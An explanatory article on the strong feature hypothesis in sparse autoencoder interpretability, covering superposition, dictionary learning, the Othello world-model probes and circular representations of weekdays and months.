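# The strong feature hypothesis in sparse autoencoder interpretability, and the arguments that it could be wrong

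## Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The strong feature hypothesis is a claim about neural networks, particularly large language models. It holds that everything such a network represents corresponds to a single direction in a space of numbers, and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. If so, a long enough list of directions would describe the network completely. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, set out the hypothesis in order to question it in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (August 2024). Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, were already working as though something like it were true, and their main tool was the sparse autoencoder.

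### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A list of n numbers is a vector, which can also be seen as a point in n-dimensional space. Activation space is the space of all vectors the network can produce at a given stage of its computation.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every layer so far. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the stream as its input and adds its output back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A transformer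 has attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which consist of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the outputs of many neurons have to share a smaller number of dimensions.

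A direction in activation space is a vector of length 1. An activation's reading along a direction is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far the activation extends in that direction. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a reading of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its reading along (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal (at right angles) to the first direction, is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. When two directions are orthogonal, adding any multiple of one to an activation doesn't change the reading along the other.

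Researchers use directions both to read a model and to change it. To read a property, they train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on activations from texts with and without that property, such as French and non-French text. A linear probe learns a direction along which the first group scores high and the second low. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Steering is better evidence that the model uses it, though adding a large enough vector can also put the model into states it would never reach by itself.

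*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) supports the idea that properties lie along directions with an old result about word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out as roughly "queen". It also points out that a neuron starts by taking a dot product, so a later layer can pick out a property in one step if the property has a direction, but needs extra layers if it doesn't. On this account, only the step from properties to activations has to be linear, and the property itself, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text.

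From here on, "feature" means a property of the input, or some other variable the network computes with, and "atom" means a direction, with nothing assumed about its meaning. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake finding a direction for finding a concept.

### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Neurons are the obvious directions to try first, since each one is an axis of its block's activation space. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether a subtle shared shape could explain this, they generated images that activate the neuron, and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts with nothing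 in common. They worried that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine one at a time.

Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues (2020), cited in the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, had already counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The argument that neurons were readable after all came back in 2026. In the residual stream, there isn't even a reason to start from the axes, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every weight matrix connected to it, and get a model with identical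 behaviour.

Olah and colleagues already suspected that networks spread a feature over many neurons, and that this lets a limited number of neurons represent more features. They called this superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* gave a way to calculate it.

### Three features in two dimensions

An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, provided it still works despite interference, the small effect each feature has on the readings of the others.

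In the smallest interesting case, three arrows of length 1 in a plane start from a common point, 120 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. The dot product of any two arrows is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5.

If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is the first arrow. Its dot products with the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving 1, 0, 0. These are the correct strengths of all three features, recovered from an activation of only two numbers.

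When the first two features are present together, the activation is the sum of their arrows. Its component along the first arrow is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, along the second also 0.5, and along the third −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The right two features show up, but at half their true strength. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as if none were.

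Superposition works only if features are rarely present together, which is why it needs sparsity. If three features are each present half the time, independently of one another, two or more are present in 57% of the cases where any is. If each is present 1% of the time, that share falls to 1%.

Elhage and colleagues let small networks find such arrangements by training. A network took in a list of feature values x, squeezed it into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and tried to recover it:

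$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a learned offset. Every feature was absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

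Storing more features than dimensions can reduce the error only because of the ReLU. Without it, the error contains a term for the squared overlap of every pair of directions, so an overlap of −0.5 adds as much error as one of +0.5. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. Small positive overlaps, such as the overlap of about 0.31 between neighbours in a regular pentagon, add little error because a negative b pushes the resulting outputs below zero as well.

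The experiment showed that superposition can happen, and why training would favour it. The authors thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. One limit is that they had to invent the data, because nobody has a true list of features for a real model. They built the data from separate features, so the experiment couldn't test whether the things a language model represents come in such units.

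### The sparse autoencoder

If a real model superposes sparse features, recovering them means finding the few directions that add up to each activation, from a list much longer than the number of dimensions. This is called dictionary learning. Finding those directions exactly is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Bricken and colleagues used an approximation, partly by choice, because a stronger method might find structure that the model's own simple layers could not access.

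The approximation is a small second network. A researcher trains it on activations from the model, which itself stays fixed; Bricken and colleagues used eight billion of them. For an activation x, it goes like this:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, giving one number per atom, and applies ReLU. The result is the code f, a list with no negative entries and, after training, mostly zeros.
2. The decoder multiplies each atom's direction by that atom's entry in f and adds everything up. The sum is the reconstruction x̂.
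3. Training adjusts both matrices, and the offsets, to lower the loss.

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The columns of W_d are the atoms, each of length 1. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The goal is a code with few nonzero entries, but gradient descent can't minimize their count directly, so the penalty adds up their absolute values instead. This also shrinks the entries. A common alternative is to keep only the k largest entries of the code and set the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and several variants.

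Dictionary width is the total number of atoms. L0 is the number of atoms active on one input, usually averaged over many inputs. A lower L0 means a sparser code.

Lee and colleagues also point out that the theory is built into the decoder's equation. The reconstruction is a sum of directions, which is the linear part, and there are more directions than dimensions, which is superposition. An autoencoder will produce a list of directions from any activations, so evidence for the theory has to come from what the atoms respond to and what they do, not from the list itself. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. It still produced atoms. Many were active on single tokens such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

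Atoms come unlabelled, so a researcher labels one by running a large body of text through the model, sorting the passages by how active the atom is, and looking for what the top passages share. Reading only the top passages can make an atom seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues warned that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing if you read only their strongest examples, so they sampled from the whole range of activity. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic script atom was active. That share was 98% where the atom was highly active and 25% where it was barely active. To label atoms in bulk, researchers have a language model write each description and then test whether it can predict the atom's activity on new text from that description alone.

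### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

*Towards Monosemanticity*, which came from the AI company Anthropic, as the toy models had, studied a very small language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The main dictionary had 4,096 atoms. One author scored atoms and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't guess what it was for. For atoms, which he judged one band of activity at a time, the median was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Replacing the neurons' real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of what the MLP block contributes to prediction. Holding an atom at a high value also made the model produce text that fitted the atom's label. This is probably the most persuasive of these findings, because the autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output.

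It was unclear whether the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the atoms in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working atoms.

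One live atom responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the atom at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another atom was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Forcing its activation up made the model report an error in correct code, and forcing it down made the model give the output that faulty code would have had without the bug. Most atoms did not simply duplicate single neurons, since for 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the atom above 0.3.

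In the discussion under his post, Smith recalls that the toy models gave theoretical reasons to expect features in superposition. This implied that something like a sparse autoencoder should find them, and then it did. He calls this "genuinely quite great science" and thinks it is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. It is much weaker evidence that they represent everything that way. Some of the measurements are also less convincing now, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines stay competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on four evaluation metrics.

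In 2024, Templeton and colleagues also found atoms for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked. They took this to suggest that the model has many more features, which larger dictionaries might extract. They acknowledged that a model could instead single out a concept by combining broader atoms, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together single out New York City. The missing boroughs are evidence of missing atoms only if a model needs a separate direction for each thing it knows, and that assumption is already close to the claim that every feature is an atom.

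## What the strong feature hypothesis claims and how it could be tested

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith separates that claim from several others that researchers usually made along with it. He has little quarrel with superposition. He worries more about the linear representation hypothesis, which papers often put as "networks represent features of the input as directions". That sentence leaves open how many of the features it covers, and Smith reads it in two ways:

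- Weak linear representation hypothesis: atoms represent some or many of the features a network uses.
- Strong linear representation hypothesis: atoms represent all of those features, or the vast majority.

Smith then adds the monosemanticity assumption, that each atom stands for one feature a person can understand in isolation. He thinks sparse autoencoder research makes this assumption without acknowledging it, and he finds it hard to state precisely because it's unclear what counts as a single meaning. The strong feature hypothesis combines this assumption with the strong linear representation hypothesis.

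Smith wrote that considerable evidence supports the weak form. Some readers doubted this, and he later conceded that a few uncontroversial examples show only that the number of such features is above zero, a weaker claim than "some or many". More examples of the same kind can't establish the strong form, because they don't show how many features the method missed.

Elhage and colleagues had already made a similar distinction in 2022. They split their hypothesis into decomposability, meaning that activations can be described in terms of independently understandable features, and linearity, meaning that each feature has a direction. They expected both properties to be widespread, which puts their claim somewhere between Smith's weak and strong forms.

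### Two claims that can come apart

Neither half of the strong feature hypothesis implies the other. All four combinations describe a possible network:

| | Every atom has one understandable meaning | Some atoms don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Atoms represent every feature** | Every variable is like the Golden Gate Bridge atom | One atom holds a loop counter |
| **Some features have no atom** | Every atom has a clear label, but the days of the week lie on a circle | One atom holds a loop counter, and the days of the week lie on a circle |

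Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which a program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. If a network did something similar within one pass through its layers, it might give the count its own direction. The count would be a real variable, since changing it would change how many times the step ran. But it would correspond to nothing in the text the model reads or writes, so a researcher who sorted passages by the atom's activity might find nothing in common among the top ones. Someone who had already worked out the procedure would understand the atom immediately.

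Nobody has shown that the residual stream contains such counters. Smith argues that ruling them out would require showing that a transformer can do only shallow computations in one pass, which is a very strong claim. He adds that atoms for "nth item in a list" do seem to exist, but an item's position in a list is a property of the text.

The circle in the bottom row comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). The days of the week are easy to understand, but they are represented as points on a circle, and a reading along one direction doesn't determine a position on a circle.

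If both claims hold, every activation is a sum of atoms at various strengths, as a sparse autoencoder's decoder assumes, and anything left over has no effect on the computation. In the discussion under his post, Smith explains that the picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* more or less requires this, with everything that doesn't fit the atoms behaving like noise. The next layer then only turns one list of strengths into another. Under the monosemanticity assumption, every entry in both lists has a label that makes sense without the others. One could therefore rewrite the entire computation as steps between understandable facts, and a large enough catalogue of atoms and their effects on one another would completely describe the model.

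Enumerative safety, the proposal to catalogue a model's features and check that none is dangerous, relies on both the strong linear representation hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption. If the strong linear representation hypothesis is false, the catalogue will omit some of the model's variables, however long it gets. The catalogue may contain every variable if only the monosemanticity assumption is false, but some entries will stay unlabelled until someone works out the program they belong to, which the catalogue was supposed to make unnecessary.

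### Whether anyone held this view

Smith concedes that he can't name anyone who firmly believes the whole strong feature hypothesis, and that many researchers probably hold more careful views. But he argues that their definitions and methods still depend on it being true.

One of Smith's examples is the definition of "feature" used by Elhage and colleagues, who considered three meanings. An arbitrary function of the input seemed too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". A property that people can understand seemed too narrow. They provisionally chose properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Smith observes that this definition makes sense only if the world contains such properties and a large enough network gives each one its own unit.

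He also cites a picture that Chris Olah and colleagues published in July 2024, which he finds hard to read as anything but the strong feature hypothesis. The accompanying text in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also contains an argument that fits his description. Olah noted that a dictionary of 13 million atoms had atoms for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He took this to suggest that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. He made the same argument about himself, since Claude has learned who Chris Olah is, yet the dictionary was far from containing a "Chris Olah" feature. As with the missing London boroughs, this follows only if each thing the model has learned has its own direction.

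The last piece of evidence is the habit of judging a dictionary by the share of its atoms that people can interpret from the passages where those atoms are active. This measure counts an atom that nobody can label as a failure of the autoencoder, but if loop counters exist, finding one would be a success. Researchers usually justified the measure by the linear representation hypothesis and superposition, but neither implies anything about what people will understand.

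If the strong feature hypothesis is meant to describe what particular researchers believed, the charge that it is a straw man has some force. Elhage and colleagues rejected the "understandable property" definition of a feature because a network might find something that nobody understands yet. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, could depend on some unfamiliar chemical structure. They called their preferred definition slightly circular and said they weren't attached to it. Olah, in the same update that contains the coffee shop example, wrote that he wasn't at all confident his definitions would last.

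The strong feature hypothesis holds up much better as a description of how the field reasoned. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, stated the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that neural nets encode information as a sum of feature vectors, without qualifiers such as "some" or "mostly". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Among the papers they sorted by how the hypothesis was used, eleven reported supporting examples, six reported counterexamples, and more than thirty took it as a reason for choosing linear methods. This last use can spread the assumption without anyone having to defend its strongest version.

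By December 2025, Smith had reviewed his own post and wished he had been bolder. He wrote that a better title would have said the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. He had come to think that one of his objections, an infinite regress about how an atom could itself understand a concept, had probably always been fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. He found it easier to defend a version which claims that atoms are the network's main internal format but not that people can interpret them, though he remained sceptical of that version too.

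He also remembered the strong feature hypothesis as extremely widespread and influential, and thought it had since become much less so. In hindsight, he noticed that he had expected readers to recognise the view with little explanation, and had been polite about it because he expected many of them to agree with it. He is the view's main critic, so his recollection isn't neutral evidence, but it fits how the literature used the hypothesis.

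### Reasons to expect directions

The hypothesis gained support partly because there are good reasons to expect something like it. If a feature has a direction, a later layer can read it in one step. Elhage and colleagues give two more reasons. The simplest algorithms produce features with directions anyway, because a neuron that compares its input with a template becomes more active as the match improves. Directions may also help a network generalise. If every mention of France adds the same vector, whatever a later layer learns to do with that vector in one context carries over to new contexts.

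In the last layer, the architecture itself guarantees some linearity. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation h with a vector u that belongs to that token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For "queen" and "king", the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot u_{\text{queen}} - h \cdot u_{\text{king}} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

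The right-hand side is a reading along a fixed vector. Whatever the earlier layers did, the final activation has to express the choice between any two next tokens in this way. Park and colleagues built a theory of linear representation on this fact in 2024. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Nobody has a good explanation yet for why the middle layers give the clearest directions.

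Still, there is plenty of evidence. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge atom, Smith mentions the refusal direction, a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. The survey lists linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political outlook, and the latitude and longitude of places.

These arguments apply best to features that a later layer has to read quickly and often. They give less reason to expect a direction for something the network works out gradually over several layers or rarely needs. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose results the survey reports, looked for a single linear map that would take a model's activation for a subject to its activation for a related object, such as from a country to its capital. They found such maps for relations whose subject and object often appear together in the training data, but not for rarer ones such as company and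 chief executive. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the model had learned both relations well. This shows that a model can learn a fact well without the linear structure a researcher expects, but it doesn't directly refute the strong form, because a linear map between two activations isn't an atom.

### The board in Othello

The hypothesis had its best-known success with a model that played Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips the opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer with eight layers on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as E3 or D6, with no rules or description of the board, and the model had to predict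 a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02%, so the model can't just have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer, which can also learn non-linear patterns, got the error down to 1.7%. They used these probes to edit the activations until they corresponded to a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board. They concluded that the model contained a board and used it, but that the board had no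 simple linear form. This looked like a clear counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes on the same trained model. These probes classified each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The table gives the share of squares each kind of probe classified correctly, from its worst layer to its best.

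| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing the likeliest state of each square at each point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

The colours were hard for a linear probe to read because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of yours, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = +1, which means it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's. On a graph with m and t as axes, the black cases sit at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases at the other two. No straight line separates them, even though m and t are each easy to read. The non-linear probe could compute m × t itself. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" pick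 out the same discs, so a linear probe limited to those turns would also have succeeded.

The 75% ceiling makes sense too. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed at random on the rest would score around 76%. The linear colour probes had therefore probably learned where the discs were and almost nothing about which player they belonged to.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model used these directions by adding them to the residual stream, for example to push a square from "yours" towards "mine". They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 test positions. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the edit and 0.10 with a single vector addition at every layer, about the same as with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. Removing a disc by pushing its square towards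 "empty" reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

The result is stronger evidence than another successful probe would be, because the hypothesis predicted a direction where an earlier study had failed to find one. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) quotes Nanda and colleagues, who speculated that models often store knowledge about the world linearly because one matrix multiplication can easily pick out a different set of linear features for each neuron.

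Their paper also reports a finding that fits the strong feature hypothesis less well. If the model worked out the board first and then used it to find the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts can find legal moves when few squares are left, and that the model runs several procedures side by side. Even in a model this small, the directions researchers had found for the state of every square didn't explain all of its behavior.

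### When a claim about directions is definite

Because of the Othello result, defenders of the hypothesis can also answer any failed probe by saying that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. This answer is sometimes correct, as it was for Othello. But if defenders can always give it, no experiment can count against the hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is only about "some" features, so anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying that this feature wasn't one of them. A confirmed case also doesn't reliably carry over to the next one. Two studies of "gender" may have measured different things, one the step from "king" to "queen" and the other the assumption that a nurse is a woman. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested, which the survey contrasts with physics, where the universe stays the same while people collect evidence. Earlier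 results on word vectors had already failed to carry over between tests. The GloVe vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test, such as "man is to woman as king is to what", but under 30% in a larger one.

One proposal is to make each claim about a single feature and to specify the model, the location inside the model, the feature, and the set of inputs. It also separates two claims that papers often treat as one: that one can read the feature linearly from the activations (formation), and that the model relies on that representation to produce its output (use).

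In plain notation, let h(x) be the activation at the chosen location for input x, and let y(x) be the correct value of the feature, such as "mine". One also has to choose a way of measuring error and a tolerance ε. The model represents the feature linearly if there are a matrix W and an offset b such that

$$\text{average error of } \big(W h(x) + b\big) \text{ as a prediction of } y(x) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

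where the average runs over the chosen set of inputs. For use, the researcher must also specify an edit to h(x), such as adding a vector. The model uses the representation if the edit changes its output in the way that a real change in the feature would.

The Othello model can be tested using activations from halfway through the network, with random legal games as inputs. If error is the share of squares misclassified and the tolerance is 5%, "mine, yours, empty" passes with an error of 1% and "black, white, empty" fails with 25%. These results don't contradict each other when the claim specifies which feature it is about. Evidence that the model uses the feature comes from the test positions with edited discs.

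A model can form a representation without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports experiments on smaller Othello models. Even a model with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read a board from its activations. But this model did not use the board to choose its moves, whereas a model with four layers did. Probes alone would not have revealed this difference.

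The definition is looser than Smith's because it uses a matrix, which can extract information from several directions at once. Days of the week arranged on a circle would therefore satisfy it, even though the survey lists circles as counterexamples to the strong form. A test of Smith's version must also require that a single direction be enough.

### What would count against each part

If the directions a model can be shown to use were no more numerous than its dimensions, that would be evidence against superposition. The weak linear representation hypothesis is now almost impossible to refute as a general statement, because it requires only that some features be represented linearly, and one convincing direction is enough. Specific claims can still be refuted, such as the claim that a certain model represents refusal linearly in its middle layers for a certain set of requests.

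A convincing counterexample to the strong form needs evidence that the model uses a variable and that no single direction captures it. Li and colleagues seemed to have both, but they lacked a reason to think that black and white were the model's own variables rather than categories the researchers had chosen. Anyone who presents a new counterexample needs such a reason. Failed steering is weaker evidence because the concept being steered may not be one of the model's own variables either. One reader of Smith's post reported that many concepts steered badly in his experiments and took this as slight evidence against the strong form, but a badly chosen concept would also steer badly.

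A single counterexample would refute the hypothesis if it covers all of a model's features, but not if it covers only the vast majority. Testing the weaker version would require knowing how many features the model uses in total, which nobody knows. Smith suggests another prediction in the discussion under his post. If a true set of atoms exists, a wide enough and well-tuned autoencoder should converge on it. He knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models.

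People can also defend the strong form by changing what "linear" means. Olah did something like this in Anthropic's July 2024 update, where he distinguished the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they are mathematically linear, meaning that features combine by addition and a more intense feature has a longer vector in the same direction. A feature with several dimensions can meet both of these conditions. Olah thought most interpretability work would change little if features turned out not to be one-dimensional, but that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if they turned out not to be mathematically linear. That is a reasonable bet, but it is a different hypothesis from the one Smith criticises, which says that each feature has one direction. Weekdays represented as a circle are evidence against that hypothesis, whether or not they are evidence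 against Olah's.

The monosemanticity assumption is the hardest to test, since someone can always say that nobody has found the right label yet. It becomes testable once a researcher decides in advance how accurate a label's predictions must be. For example, the test could require that someone who has the label but knows nothing about the other atoms can predict, on new text, both when the atom is active and what changing it does. A loop counter would fail that test, even though anyone who understood the loop could predict the counter's value exactly.

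## Concepts that need more than one direction

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero and each later day 51.4 degrees further around. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The table shows the readings along each of two directions.

| Direction | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
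|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's own | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| A quarter of the way to Tuesday | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62 along Monday's direction, so the value gives a day's distance from Monday but not whether the day comes before or after it. The tilted direction gives the seven days different values, but in the wrong order, with Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the circle included times between the days, the tilted direction would also give the same value to different times, because all points on a line perpendicular to it share a value, and a line that crosses the circle generally meets it at two points.

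"One day later" isn't the addition of a fixed vector either. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and the same step takes it to (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and still closer in angle to Thursday than to any other day. Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), straight below Thursday. The operation that works for every day is a rotation by θ = 51.4 degrees:

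$$x' = x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

Both new coordinates depend on both old ones, so a layer that computes the next day this way has to read two directions together.

The circle of days can also be described with one-dimensional atoms. A layer can subtract 0.8 from the reading along Monday's direction and apply ReLU, which leaves a positive number for Monday and zero for every other day. Doing the same for each day gives seven atoms in a plane, much like the five features that formed a pentagon in the toy models of superposition. This accounts for the days but not for their order, which Jake Mendel (2024) argued is the interesting part in *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Superposition explains why directions would overlap as little as possible, but not why Tuesday's direction would lie between Monday's and Wednesday's.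 A circle in a plot is therefore weak evidence for a two-dimensional feature until someone shows that a model computes with it.

### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al.) distinguishes truly two-dimensional features from pairs of one-dimensional features plotted together. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b that are either independent, meaning p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or mutually exclusive. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts. Dog breeds are mutually exclusive parts if each breed has its own direction and a dog has only one breed. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

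A continuous circle can't be split into independent coordinates, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, whichever way the axes point. No part of the circle is really one-dimensional either, since no straight line contains more than two of its points. The seven days of the week, as separate points on a circle, are a borderline case, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the points.

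In practice, Engels and colleagues treat reducibility as a matter of degree and measure it with two scores. One is the least information that the two coordinates share under any rotation, and the other is the largest fraction of points that fit into a narrow straight band. For the days of the week in GPT-2 small, the coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits and the best band held 47.5% of the points. Typical candidates looked more reducible on both scores, though Engels and colleagues concede that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

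To find candidates without choosing the concepts in advance, they used sparse autoencoders, which tend to cover a circle with many similar atoms. They grouped atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the two scores combined. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The distance from the centre varied with how strongly the atoms activated, so the researchers thought the full shape was closer to a cone.

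The evidence so far is about the shape of the representations. A test of whether the models use these circles had 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what random guessing among the days or months would give, even though it has the circles.

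They then edited the activation at the day's token in the two larger models. To do this, they fitted a linear map from the five directions in which activations varied most to positions on a circle. The edit moved the position on the circle, for example from Monday's to Friday's, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so only the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

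The edit also usually worked better than copying over all five directions. That comparison somewhat favours the circle, because copying left the rest of the activation in place, which could still contain traces of the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

A plane derived from the autoencoder's atoms worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing in that plane put the new answer's score an average of 2.01 points above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the task. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 left the two answers about level. These results make it unlikely that the circle is just an artefact of fitting a map to 49 prompts.

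Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activation to a grid of points inside and outside the circle and recorded the model's answer at each point. They concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. If it used a single direction, the answers would form parallel stripes across the plane. But seven separate day atoms would divide the plane into wedges just as a continuous circle would, if the model answered with the day whose atom had the largest reading. The experiments are strong evidence against a single direction for the day, but they don't rule out seven separate directions.

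Activations for times early or late in a day might help to decide. In Mistral, activations for phrases such as "very late on Monday" lay on Tuesday's side of Monday, and those for "very early on Monday" lay on Sunday's side. This suggests that position varies continuously, but it is again evidence of shape, since the researchers only plotted these points.

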